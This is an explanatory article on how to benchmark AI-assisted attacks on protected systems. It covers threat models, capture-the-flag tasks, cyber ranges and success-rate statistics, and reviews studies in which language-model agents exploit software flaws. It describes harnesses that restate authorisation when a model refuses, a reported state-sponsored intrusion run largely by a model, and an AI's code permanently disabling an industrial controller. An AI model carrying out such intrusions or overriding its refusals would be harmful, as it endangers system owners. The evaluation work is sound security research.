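# How to benchmark AI-assisted attacks on access-control and protected systems

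## What a benchmark of AI-assisted attacks measures

A benchmark of AI-assisted attacks is a standardised test of how well an AI system can break into a protected computer, network, application or device. AI companies run such tests on their own models, government institutes run them to estimate how much harm a model could do if criminals used it, and academics run them to compare methods. People also use the results to judge the defences the AI was tested against.

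### Access control and protected systems

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who may enter a system or use a resource. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary applies the term both to requests to use information and computing services and to requests to enter physical places such as federal buildings and border crossings.

The most familiar case is a login, where the user supplies a password, a PIN or a fingerprint. Some systems require two or more such proofs together, which TechTarget's *What is access control* calls multifactor authentication. After login, file permissions control what each user can open, so a payroll clerk may be able to open the salary spreadsheet while a colleague logged in to the same machine cannot. Large organisations often assign permissions to roles instead of individuals to save administrative work, as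 IEEE's *Access Control* explains. A company network can also use software to check a user's credentials and the condition of their laptop before letting it connect.

A door reader works on the same principle. *The anatomy of an access control reader* (Jones, Williams and Anthi, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The reader picks up a number from the card and passes it to a control unit, which checks whether the number is on record, whether it may be used for this door at this hour, and whether a second proof such as a PIN is necessary. If the checks pass, the control unit releases the lock. A central server holds the master record and supplies the control units with copies. Jones and colleagues point out that the control unit decides about a card number rather than a person, which leaves open how to tell whether the rightful holder presented the card. Passwords have the same gap, because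 a login page can't distinguish an employee from an intruder who has the employee's password.

A protected system is any computer, network, application or device with security measures meant to keep unauthorised users out. Access control is usually one of several such measures. NIST's entry *access control mechanism* lists hardware, software, physical controls and working procedures among the safeguards used to detect and deny unauthorised access and to permit authorised access. Permitting authorised access matters in testing too, because a defence that blocked everyone, including staff, would do very well against any attacker.

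### An AI that advises and an AI that acts

An AI-assisted attack is one in which an AI does part or all of the work, and the share varies a great deal. A person may sit at the keyboard, ask a chatbot what to try next and carry out the advice. Or the AI may be an agent: software lets the model issue commands itself, read what comes back and choose its next step. The attack is autonomous when no person helps during the attempt. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes both set-ups and one in between, where an expert watches the agent and gives it hints as it goes along. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.)

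Attackers have already used agents in real intrusions. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses a campaign reported by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A group that Anthropic assessed as Chinese state-sponsored targeted roughly 30 organisations and used a model to carry out most of the intrusion.

The difference determines whose ability a benchmark score reflects. Someone working with a chatbot brings their own skill, so the score measures the person and the chatbot together, and a different person might have got a different score.

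### Testbeds, baselines and benchmarks

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) takes its basic definitions from the dictionary. A testbed is "any device, facility, or means for testing something in development", and a baseline is a set of observations or data used for comparison. "Benchmark" has two senses. It can mean a standard for judging other things, and a baseline can serve as a benchmark in this sense. For example, if a professional breaks into seven out of ten machines in a day, an AI's result can be compared with that. "Benchmark" can also mean a standardised problem, and Happe and Cito count a testbed as a benchmark in this sense when it consists of several separate test cases and allows a success rate to be measured.

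Many of those test cases are capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs. The organiser hides a secret string, the flag, on a vulnerable machine, and the attacker scores by returning it, so grading only requires comparing two strings. Public competitions also record how human players did, which Ghanem values as a free baseline. But players publish their solutions too. A model may have been trained on these or may find them during the test, a problem known as contamination, and a good score may then reflect access to the solutions more than skill. CTF scores are also all or nothing. An agent that clears nine of ten obstacles gets the same zero as one that clears none, unless the tester records partial progress separately.

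CTFs include code-breaking, forensics and logic puzzles. Happe and Cito doubt that this mixture represents well the work of penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, built for attack and defence exercises. AISI describes its own ranges as expert-built networks in which the attacker must follow a chain of weaknesses from one machine to the next. Ghanem explains that the institute moved towards ranges because a typical CTF consists at best of a handful of small Linux environments, all visible to one another, with few false trails. A company network has several operating systems, barriers between its parts and much that is useless to an intruder, and much of a real attack is tedious exploration that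 competition organisers would not put players through. Ranges are expensive to build, partly because the people who know how to build them are busy defending real networks.

A scenario is one target together with its starting conditions and goal. A run is one complete attempt by one AI system at one scenario. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together, so the same model can score differently in two laboratories that use different harnesses, even if neither has made a mistake.

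Anthropic also distinguishes a run's transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from its outcome, the state of the world at the end. A booking agent may write that it has reserved a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, an agent's report that it broke into a system doesn't prove that it did.

### The parts of a threat model

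A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they start with, what they want, and what resources and obstacles they have. If one part changes, an AI that failed against a machine may succeed against it.

Tests differ first in the access they give the attacker at the start. Some put the attacker outside the network, with only the address of a target. Others begin with a foothold, meaning access to one machine inside the network. Penetration testers call this an "assumed breach", and AISI's ranges start this way. Success in such a test shows what an intruder could do once inside, but not how hard it is to get in.

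Knowledge of the target can matter as much. An attacker who has a description of the weakness only has to exploit it, while one without a description has to find it, and may first have to work out which machine to attack. Test builders affect the search even when they tell the AI nothing, because they usually plant a route for it to find. Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI has built, has no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

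The goal may be to find a flag (a hidden string), copy a customer database, control the whole network or cause a physical effect such as stopping a machine. Ghanem objects that finding the string in a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise leaves out most of what an attacker wants. For example, getting data out of a network unnoticed takes more than reading it.

Budget covers time, money and the number of steps the AI may take. In the studies that Happe and Cito reviewed, time limits ranged from ten minutes to 48 hours per run, and a failure at ten minutes may only mean that the limit was too short. The number of tries is a separate limit. Each test run normally starts on a fresh copy of the target. Some attack methods work only part of the time, and when one fails against a real system, it can crash the target and close off that route.

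The last part is who is defending. An active defender is a person or program that watches for the attack during the run and responds to it. Without one, the AI doesn't need to avoid detection. Ghanem would check whether an agent can avoid getting caught before almost anything else, but finds it very hard to get CTFs with good monitoring. AISI has written that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, although Zero Energy has since brought in stronger security controls.

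### Four claims and the evidence for each

Guidance for evaluators asks them to settle what they are measuring before they start. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government AI bodies, gives the reason: a precise definition limits the claims that can follow from the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* adds that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective an evaluator might have. With attacks, four claims are easy to run together:

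1. The attack is possible.
2. The attack succeeds at a certain rate.
3. AI makes the attack easier than it was without AI.
4. A given defence fails, or holds.

One genuine success is enough for a proof of concept, which shows that an attack is possible under the stated conditions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network built by AISI, in 2 of 10 attempts. Either success would have been sufficient. The evidence has to include the threat model, which states the conditions, and a check that the AI got in by attacking the system. NAAIMES warns of models that reach a high score by searching for the answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment.

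Measuring a success rate requires repeated runs with the same model, harness and budget. If the AI succeeds in two runs out of ten, the measured rate is 20%, but with so few runs the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 5% to 50%. A thousand runs of the same scenario would give a much more precise estimate, but only for the network in that scenario. To estimate how the AI would do against other companies, the tester needs many different scenarios.

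What a success rate means for an attacker also depends on whether they can retry unnoticed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. With p = 75% and three runs, the chance of at least one success is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed is about 42%. The 98% applies to an intruder who can retry unnoticed, while one whom the first failure would expose has only the 75% chance of a single run. A report of "success within k tries" is therefore almost useless unless it states k.

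Showing that AI makes an attack easier requires a baseline. A human uplift study measures whether people do better with an AI than with the "status quo", which might be an internet search. The cleanest design randomly assigns people of similar skill to work with or without the AI, on the same tasks and with the same amount of time. For an autonomous agent, the baseline may be an older automated tool or a human professional working on the same scenario. An agent's success alone doesn't show that AI made the attack easier, even if the target is impressive, because an older free tool might also have succeeded.

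AI can also make attacks easier without making new kinds of attack possible. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses was new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. These findings are good evidence of what is happening to organisations, but weaker evidence of how much AI contributed, because nobody can observe what would have happened over the same period without it.

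One attack that gets past a defence shows that the defence can fail, as long as the defence was switched on and properly set up. AISI ran AI agents against its own staging environment, a rehearsal copy with the same defences as the live system, and one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity as a security event. Other products, or the same one with different settings, would need their own tests. To show how much a defence helps, the tester has to run the same attacker against the same target with the defence on and with it off, and compare the attacker's success rates.

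Showing that a defence holds is much harder, because a failed attack is weak evidence that the defence works. The attack may have failed because the budget was too small, the harness was clumsy, or the model refused the task. The scenario itself may also be faulty. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a leading model scores zero over many runs, the most likely explanation is a broken task. Even in a sound test, a failure is evidence only about the attacker that failed. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt, which might have suggested that the network was secure, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in every completed run. A failure is stronger evidence when the same attacker succeeds with the defence off, when it had ample time and attempts, and when the records show that the defence stopped it. It still does not show whether the defence would stop the next model.

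## Small demonstrations and what they can show

Much of the early evidence on AI-assisted attacks comes from tests with only a few targets and runs. Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers from 2023 to 2025 that together describe 18 prototype attack systems built on language models. Their counts show what conclusions a typical study from that period could support.

### How small the tests were

The studies had a median of 15 tasks and three models. The smallest used a single virtual machine, and the largest used 200 competition puzzles. Most studies ran each model between one and six times, and one made ten runs. All but two test sets used single machines as targets, and none had an active defender. Every test set followed the "jeopardy" format of CTF competitions, in which players work through separate puzzles undisturbed. In the other common format, teams attack each other's networks while protecting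 their own.

Baselines were scarce too. Only one study compared its AI with logs of human penetration testers working on the tasks, and two compared theirs with conventional security scanners. Seven used an earlier AI prototype, which can show that one AI system outperforms another but not that using AI is better than working without it. A conventional tool can also be a poor baseline. Happe and Cito note that one popular web scanner stops its basic scan after a minute by default, so a study that doesn't report the settings may have compared its AI with a scan that was cut short.

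Happe and Cito recommend running each model at least five times, with a step limit of at least 32 per run. They ask for at least one leading model and one open-weight model. Testers should include a baseline from humans or automated tools, record costs and partial progress, and read the transcripts to see where runs went wrong. Names and file locations should vary between copies of the test so that memorised solutions help less. They also recommend including multi-step attacks on untidy networks, even though these are harder to score than a single, clean weakness.

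The figure of five runs is a convention taken from the averages in the papers reviewed. Five runs don't give a precise estimate of the success rate. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, and five failures with one as high as 43%.

Extra runs also add little if they all follow the same route. Happe's early experiments used a training machine with several weaknesses side by side, and the models kept exploiting the same easy one. The team later built a separate machine for each class of weakness.

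### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), a study in the review that made headlines, tested whether AI agents could attack real software through publicly known flaws. Two months earlier, the same group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had published a similar test on mock websites. Siebel School's *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* reports that the agents in the earlier test exploited 73.3% of the flaws they tried. It also quotes a press article on the April study, which said existing AI could let hackers "automate exploits for public vulnerabilities in minutes flat".

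A "one-day" flaw is public but not yet repaired on the system under attack. Fourteen of the 15 flaws came from the CVE list, a public register that gives each known flaw a number and a short description. The other came from an academic paper. The affected software included websites, a Python package and a program for running applications in isolation from one another. All of it was open source, because the researchers had to rebuild the vulnerable version in a sandbox. Eight of the flaws were rated high or critical in severity.

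The agent was a model with a web browser, a command line and a few other general tools, including web search. Fang and colleagues tried ten models, gave each five attempts at every flaw, and judged success by hand. With the public description of the flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one attempt, and the other nine models exploited none. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one (7%).

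With so few flaws, these percentages are rough. The Wilson interval is a standard confidence interval for a success rate, and it behaves sensibly with small samples. For an observed rate p over n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its centre and half-width are:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 13 of 15, the interval is centred on 79% with a half-width of 17 percentage points, so it runs from about 62% to 96%. For 1 of 15, it runs from about 1% to 30%. The simpler formula in many introductory textbooks would put the upper end for 13 of 15 at 104%. The intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that the description made a difference.

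The 15 flaws weren't a random sample of a larger collection, because the researchers left out closed-source software and everything they couldn't rebuild. The calculation assumes they were, so its intervals don't account for the possibility that other flaws are harder or easier as a group.

The 87% figure applies to an intruder who reads a public notice about a flaw and attacks a system whose owner hasn't installed the repair. Without the notice, the figure for the same software is 7%. The 87% is more relevant to an organisation deciding how quickly it must install updates, and the 7% to one that wants to know whether an AI will break into software with no publicly known flaws. Headlines that gave only the 87% left readers to guess which situation it described.

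Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. So the description seems to have helped it exploit flaws as well as find them.

The 87% also counts a flaw as exploited if any of the five attempts on it worked. Of all 75 runs, 30 succeeded, or 40%. Every attempt failed on two of the flaws, so the success rate on the other 13 was 30 of 65, or about 46%. The 40% is the better guide to how likely an intruder with only one chance is to succeed.

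The study is weak evidence that AI made these attacks easier. Fang and colleagues ran two conventional scanners, which found nothing. But the scanners don't cover several of the flaws, and the researchers acknowledge that these tools cannot carry out an attack on their own. They also estimate that each successful attack cost $8.80, based on an average of $3.52 per run and the 40% success rate, compared with $25 for a human expert. The $25 assumes half an hour's work at $50 an hour. Nobody timed an expert on the 15 flaws, so the claim that the AI was 2.8 times cheaper depends on a guess about how long the work would take.

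### Did GPT-4 work out the attacks?

The sharpest criticism concerned the agent's web search. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found that the official database entries for 11 of the flaws linked to public exploits, most of them only a few lines long. An agent with a flaw's description and a search engine could have looked up the attack and copied it. Rohlf, who had disputed the group's website study in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, argued that GPT-4 was acting as an intelligent scanner that combined existing material. In Rohlf's own trial with a description and no search, GPT-4 failed on one of the flaws because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained.

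Rohlf also objected to the small sample and to the secrecy. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request, and they published neither the agent's code nor its output. The secrecy also limits Rohlf's own argument. He showed that GPT-4 could have copied the attacks, but without the transcripts nobody outside the group can tell whether it did. Running the agent with the description but no web access would have settled much of the question.

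The dispute matters less to owners of unpatched software than to anyone using the 87% to judge GPT-4's ability. Criminals can also search for published exploits, and a copied attack does as much damage as an original one. But if the agent mostly copied, its score is a poor guide to how it would do in the days after a flaw becomes public and before anyone has published an exploit.

In an interview with Gregory (2024) for IBM, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology described language models as co-pilots that need human instruction, and wondered whether the runs had happened without human intervention. The paper describes an autonomous agent, but again there are no public transcripts to check.

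The Illinois group does not seem to have answered Rohlf directly, but its next study came closest to a reply. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 on 14 web application flaws that all became public after the model's training data ended. This time the agents had no description of the flaws, and the researchers made sure the agents didn't search for them online. One agent planned the work, and others specialised in particular kinds of weakness and had background documents on them. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of single attempts. A lone agent of the earlier design exploited about half as many flaws within five attempts.

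If 42% means six of the 14 flaws, the Wilson interval is about 21% to 67%. The result still shows that GPT-4 could find and exploit some flaws without looking them up, and that the 7% depended on the harness as well as the model. The search engine's contribution to the original 87% remains unknown because Zhu and colleagues changed the flaws and the agent design at the same time.

### What happened with other flaws and later models

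The group's own larger test soon showed that the 87% was a poor guide to performance on other flaws. For *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 critical flaws in web applications, calling earlier sets too small and too narrow in the types of attack they covered. They gave every application the same eight possible goals, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a protected table, and a program on the target checked whether the agent had achieved any of them. Given a description of the flaw, the best team of agents succeeded on at most 13% of the flaws within five attempts.

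If that means five of the 40 flaws, the Wilson interval is about 5% to 26%. The interval for the original 15 flaws began at 62%, so chance within each sample probably doesn't explain the gap. The flaws, agents and scoring method all differed, and the published figures can't separate their effects. The researchers needed between 5 and 24 hours to rebuild each flaw and confirm that a working attack existed, which is part of the reason small tests are common.

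The 13% figure is also out of date. *CyberEvolver* (2026) collects reported results on CVE-Bench, which rise from between 7% and 12.5% in March 2025 to 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The earliest and latest results aren't strictly comparable, because the 90% covers only 34 of the 40 tasks and researchers had found problems with the validity of the benchmark's original version. Even so, the rise is so large that neither figure from the Illinois group is a good guide to current models.

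*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) also bears on Rohlf's suspicion that models only reuse existing exploits. It tested Anthropic's models on flaws that the software maker had already fixed. The agent had no internet access and had to work out each flaw, and how to attack it, by comparing the software before and after the fix. Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and 8 of 21 in the core of Windows. The Windows flaws all became public after the models' training data ended.

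To count as a success in the Firefox test, an exploit had to work on the vulnerable version and fail on the repaired one. This rules out exploits that relied on some unrelated weakness. The threat model is again specific, because the agent attacked only the engine, not the full browser, and the researchers note that an attacker would still have to find victims and avoid detection. Within those limits, the model could not have downloaded the answer.

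*ExploitGym*, a larger test of the same ability, reports that Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. Both models still produced some working exploits when the testers turned on widely used defences.

### Two systems and three training machines

Small tests have continued alongside the large ones. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) at the University of Virginia compared two versions of PentestGPT, a harness that organises a model's work on a penetration test. In the older version, the model plans the attack and proposes each command, and a person types it in without choosing or correcting anything. The newer version runs autonomously. The researchers paired the older version with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model run on university computers, and the newer one with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

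The targets were three public training machines called Metasploitable 2, Bob and Tr0ll. In the standard condition, the Claude system succeeded in all nine of its runs, three on each machine. The Kimi system succeeded in all five runs on Metasploitable 2 but failed its only run on Bob and both runs on Tr0ll. It completed seven steps on the researchers' checklist for Bob and between seven and nine of the 14 steps for Tr0ll.

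These results are stronger evidence that the systems differ than the small number of runs suggests. Three of the five runs on Tr0ll succeeded, all of them by the Claude system. If the two systems were equally good, the ten ways to distribute three successes over five runs would be equally likely, so the chance of this split would be 1 in 10. On Bob, where three of four runs succeeded, the chance would be 1 in 4. The chance of both splits would be 1 in 40.

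But the test can't show what caused the difference, because the model, the harness, the degree of autonomy and the way the system kept its notes all changed. Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge this and call their comparison descriptive. Claude might have done just as well in the old harness, or Kimi in the new one.

The size of the gap is also unknown. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 44%, while one failure in one run is compatible with a rate as high as 79%. The counted runs are also a selected group, because the researchers excluded crashes, refusals by the model's provider and runs that hit the step limit while still making progress. Those exclusions are reasonable in a study of how well the agent reasons, but an attacker would face all of these problems. Anthropic's restrictions interrupted some early runs until the team obtained approved access.

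Another part of the study changed one main thing at a time. The researchers compared runs of each system with and without an extra memory of what it had already examined. On Tr0ll, the Claude system needed an average of 6.3 decisions with the memory and 9.0 without, a reduction of 30%. Lovelace and colleagues do not attribute this reduction to the memory. The agent never repeated earlier work in either condition, so there was no repetition for the memory to prevent. Runs under identical conditions also varied widely. On Bob, standard runs cost from $1.84 to $10.28. With three runs per condition, a 30% difference can easily be due to chance.

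Measured against the four kinds of claim, the study shows that both systems can break into at least one of these machines, and that the Claude system can break into all three. It gives no precise success rate. It doesn't compare the systems with a person or a conventional tool, so it can't show that AI made the attack easier. It also doesn't test whether any defence holds, because the machines were built as targets and nobody was defending them. All three machines have published solutions, which the models may have seen in training.

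### An industrial controller

The security company Forescout published a still smaller demonstration that targeted one device, a programmable logic controller made by WAGO. Such controllers are small industrial computers that operate equipment like pumps and valves. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a recent hacking campaign had targeted controllers at US water utilities, energy companies and factories.

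Forescout's researchers already had a working attack on one model of WAGO controller and wanted to know whether Anthropic's Claude could adapt it to a similar model. Claude could use analysis tools and test its code on the physical device, but a researcher steered it away from dead ends, supplied technical context and corrected false leads.

The attack eventually let the researchers run code of their choosing on the controller without logging in. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time over several days and cost $535.74 in model usage. These figures exclude the earlier stages and the researcher's pay. When the team then tried to extend the attack, Claude's code permanently disabled the device.

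Forescout's demonstration is a proof of concept for an AI-assisted attack by an expert who had an existing attack on a related model and a controller to practise on. We can't calculate a success rate from it, because the researchers had one target and stopped when they had a working attack, after several failed sessions. Forescout also grants that the same researcher could arguably have done the job without AI in less time, for less money and with the controller intact. The demonstration therefore doesn't establish that AI made this attack easier, and may even suggest that AI made it harder. The report describes no monitoring that the attack had to evade.

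### What one success can settle

The strongest case for small demonstrations is that a single success refutes a claim that something cannot be done. The WAGO test, for example, showed that AI-assisted attacks on such controllers are possible.

One success can also justify an immediate repair. If an attack works on a company's own equipment, the company doesn't need to know whether it works 5% or 95% of the time before installing an update. An intruder may only need to succeed once, and the update costs the same either way.

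Microsoft publishes a rating of how likely each flaw it repairs is to be exploited, and customers may postpone updates for the unlikely ones. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Xiao and colleagues' test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Claude Mythos Preview crashed the system through 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one rated "Exploitation Unlikely". One success doesn't contradict a rating of "unlikely", but it is a good reason not to postpone that particular update.

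What a success disproves depends on the conditions. The WAGO demonstration disproves the claim that no AI can help an expert adapt this attack, but not the claim that no AI can do it alone. Similarly, GPT-4's 13 successes with a description did not show whether it could succeed without one. Its single success without a description showed that it could, even though it scored only 1 in 15.

### Why one result gives no rate

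Demonstrations often don't report the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate. If a tester decides in advance on a single run and it succeeds, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is 21% to 100%. Even that wide interval assumes the tester would have reported a failure. A tester who keeps trying until the attack works will eventually have a success to report, unless the attack is impossible. An attack that works only 3% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If the report describes only the successful try, readers can't distinguish this attack from one that works every time.

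A single failure is just as uninformative about the success rate, which could still be as high as 79%. It takes 73 failures with no successes to bring the upper end of the interval below 5%.

Neither of GPT-4's two failures seems to have been caused by a defence, so neither is good evidence that the system was secure. Fang and colleagues attribute one to a website that was hard for the agent to navigate and the other to a flaw description in Chinese, which may have confused it. Rohlf found that GPT-4 could explain the Chinese text well when asked, so a small change to the set-up might have turned that failure into a success.

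If an attack failed because the model really was too weak, the failure may not be reassuring for long. Forescout repeated a comparison of AI models after a year. In the first round, 93% of the models failed to develop an exploit. In the second, half could produce a working one autonomously.

Readers also need further evidence before applying a result to other targets. After nine successes in nine standard runs on three training machines, Lovelace and colleagues tried the newer PentestGPT on a fourth, Enigma, which requires a longer chain of steps. They used a different Claude model, Opus 5, and allowed more decisions per run. All three runs used up their budget without gaining even a foothold. A reader would have expected success from the first nine runs alone, and might have concluded from the last three alone that the system couldn't break into anything.

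The WAGO controllers were much more alike than those training machines. They came from the same manufacturer and contained the same flaw. The researchers started with an attack that already worked on one controller, but an expert and an AI still needed more than eight hours of session time to make it work on the other.

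## Four hundred runs against one target

The studies that Happe and Cito reviewed ran each model at most ten times, which is too few to show how much an AI attacker's results vary between runs. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran each of four models 100 times against the same kind of vulnerable machine, with the same prompt and harness. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and qwen2.5-coder:14b, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Erdem, an independent researcher, collected the 400 runs over about 60 hours in March 2026 and published all the logs.

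### The machine and the scoring

The target offered three services, each with a deliberate weakness. A practice web shop was vulnerable to SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a website's database. The remote login had a weak password. The file server was open to anyone and held a file of login details. A run was a full success if the agent detected the web flaw, obtained a working login and listed the file. These goals were modest, since the web flaw, for instance, counted as detected as soon as a scanning tool reported it.

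The model proposed one command at a time, and the harness ran it and returned the output, for up to 25 steps. The prompt described the work as an authorised security assessment, named suitable tools and set out an order of attack. When a model repeated itself or stayed too long in one phase, the harness prompted it to move on. If a model refused in the first two steps, the harness restated the authorisation. The scores therefore reflect performance with substantial guidance.

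### How each model failed

| Model | Full success | Stopped after provider errors | Declared the job finished too early | Gave up within three steps | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 23 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 0 | 52 | 20 | 3 |

Gemini ended eight runs early because the target machine didn't respond to a common check for whether a computer is online, and Gemini concluded that it was switched off. Qwen usually stopped too soon. In 52 runs it reported that it had finished, typically after reaching only one or two of the three goals. GPT-4o-mini hit the step limit in 72 runs. In 49 of those, it had already reached all three goals but kept exploring. In the other 23, it ran out of steps before reaching all three, so a higher limit might have raised its score.

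The ranking also depends on what counts as success. GPT-4o-mini reached at least one goal in all 100 runs, while Gemini reached none in eight of its runs. An intruder who needs only one way in might prefer GPT-4o-mini, even though it had 56 full successes and Gemini had 85.

### Outages recorded as refusals

An earlier draft of the paper reported that Claude refused the task in 42% of runs. Erdem then checked the logs and found that Claude had never refused. Of 1,135 requests to Anthropic's servers, 91 (8%) had returned an overload error. The harness recorded these errors as refusals and ended the run if one came after the second step.

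The evidence for this correction is strong. All 91 entries contained the same error text and arrived after half a second on average, while Claude's real answers took two to five seconds. In one run, Claude had worked on the target for four steps before the error appeared, with no change to the prompt. Other customers reported the same error during the same period.

Anyone relying on the draft would have mistaken an overloaded server for a safety feature. In the corrected results, no refusal persisted after the harness's reminder in any of the 400 runs. This finding applies only to a prompt that presents the attack as authorised, because Erdem tried no other.

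### What to do with the 39 interrupted runs

Claude's 61% success rate reflects outages on Anthropic's servers as well as the model's ability. By the paper's own counts, every unsuccessful Claude run had a provider error, so excluding the 39 interrupted runs leaves 61 successes in 61 runs. This contradicts Erdem's argument that, because the outages had nothing to do with the model's behaviour, excluding those runs would widen the confidence interval but keep the estimate near 60%.

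That 100% is a little too generous, because runs with errors were put in the group of 39 only if they failed. Three other runs had errors but recovered and reached all three goals. A fairer method drops every run with an error, whether or not it succeeded. This removes 42 runs and leaves 58, all full successes. The 95% Wilson interval for 58 out of 58 is about 94% to 100%.

Dropping runs with errors can introduce bias. Longer runs make more requests and are therefore more likely to hit an outage, so quick failures should be over-represented among the runs without errors. None of those runs was a quick failure, so this bias probably doesn't explain Claude's perfect record.

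Claude therefore ranks well below Gemini if all 100 runs count, but above it if only the uninterrupted runs count. The 61% figure applies to an attacker who depended on that service that night and gave up at the first serious error. The 58 out of 58 is a better measure of how the model performs, and of what an attacker who waited and tried again could expect.

An interrupted run might have failed even without the interruption. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a programming benchmark where up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the test infrastructure. When the engineers gave the agents more memory and computing power, the error rate fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Some crashed because the agent itself had used too much memory,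 and excluding those would hide a real weakness. Claude, by contrast, had no influence over how busy Anthropic's servers were.

A sensible rule is to repeat runs interrupted by an outside fault, count failures caused by the agent, and publish the number of each. The tester should set this rule before seeing any results. Erdem's harness only partly followed the rule. It deleted and repeated runs in which the provider failed throughout, but kept those that an outage cut short.

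The outages also came in clusters. Claude detected the web flaw in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, so a small test early in the night would have shown a much higher detection rate than one just before dawn. Anthropic recommends spreading runs across several days and times of day.

### Other differences between the models' conditions

Erdem disclosed two more differences between the models' conditions. One was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Erdem intended to run every model at 0.3, but the harness didn't send Anthropic a value, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. A higher temperature normally makes runs differ more from one another, so Erdem left Claude out of the comparison of how varied the attacks were. In 100 runs each, GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences of phases, qwen 69 and Gemini 48. Erdem assumes that temperature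 doesn't systematically raise or lower success rates, but did not test this.

The other difference was in conversation history. Qwen had the full history of each run, while the other three models had only the original instructions and roughly the last five exchanges. This could affect whether a model reuses login details it found earlier. Qwen tried the login details from the file server on the remote login in 57% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49%, while Claude and Gemini never did.

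History can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini had the same short history as Claude and Gemini. The order of attack probably mattered more. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually went to the file server first. Claude and Gemini tended to follow the prompt's order, which put the file server last, so they attacked the login before they could find anything to reuse. Their apparent lack of skill may therefore come from following the instructions.

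The runs didn't all start from a clean state either, because a scanning tool kept its results from earlier runs and all but two of the 400 runs could draw on them. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds per run without changing the number of steps. The models also ran one after another, two on one copy of the machine and two on another, so differences between days or copies could look like differences between models.

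### How much a hundred runs add to five

Three successes in five runs and 61 in 100 give almost the same success rate, but the Wilson interval is about 23% to 88% for five runs and 51% to 70% for 100. A tester with only the five-run result could not tell an attacker with qwen's 25% success rate from one with Gemini's 85%, because both rates lie inside the interval.

The formulas for the Wilson interval's centre and half-width follow from one rule: include every true rate under which the observed result would not be very surprising. For an observed rate r in n runs, a possible true rate p belongs in the 95% interval if

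|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the true rate and the rate observed in n runs. If the true rate were 88%, for example, the standard error for five runs would be about 14 percentage points. The observed 60% is about 1.96 standard errors below 88%, which is why the interval ends at 88%.

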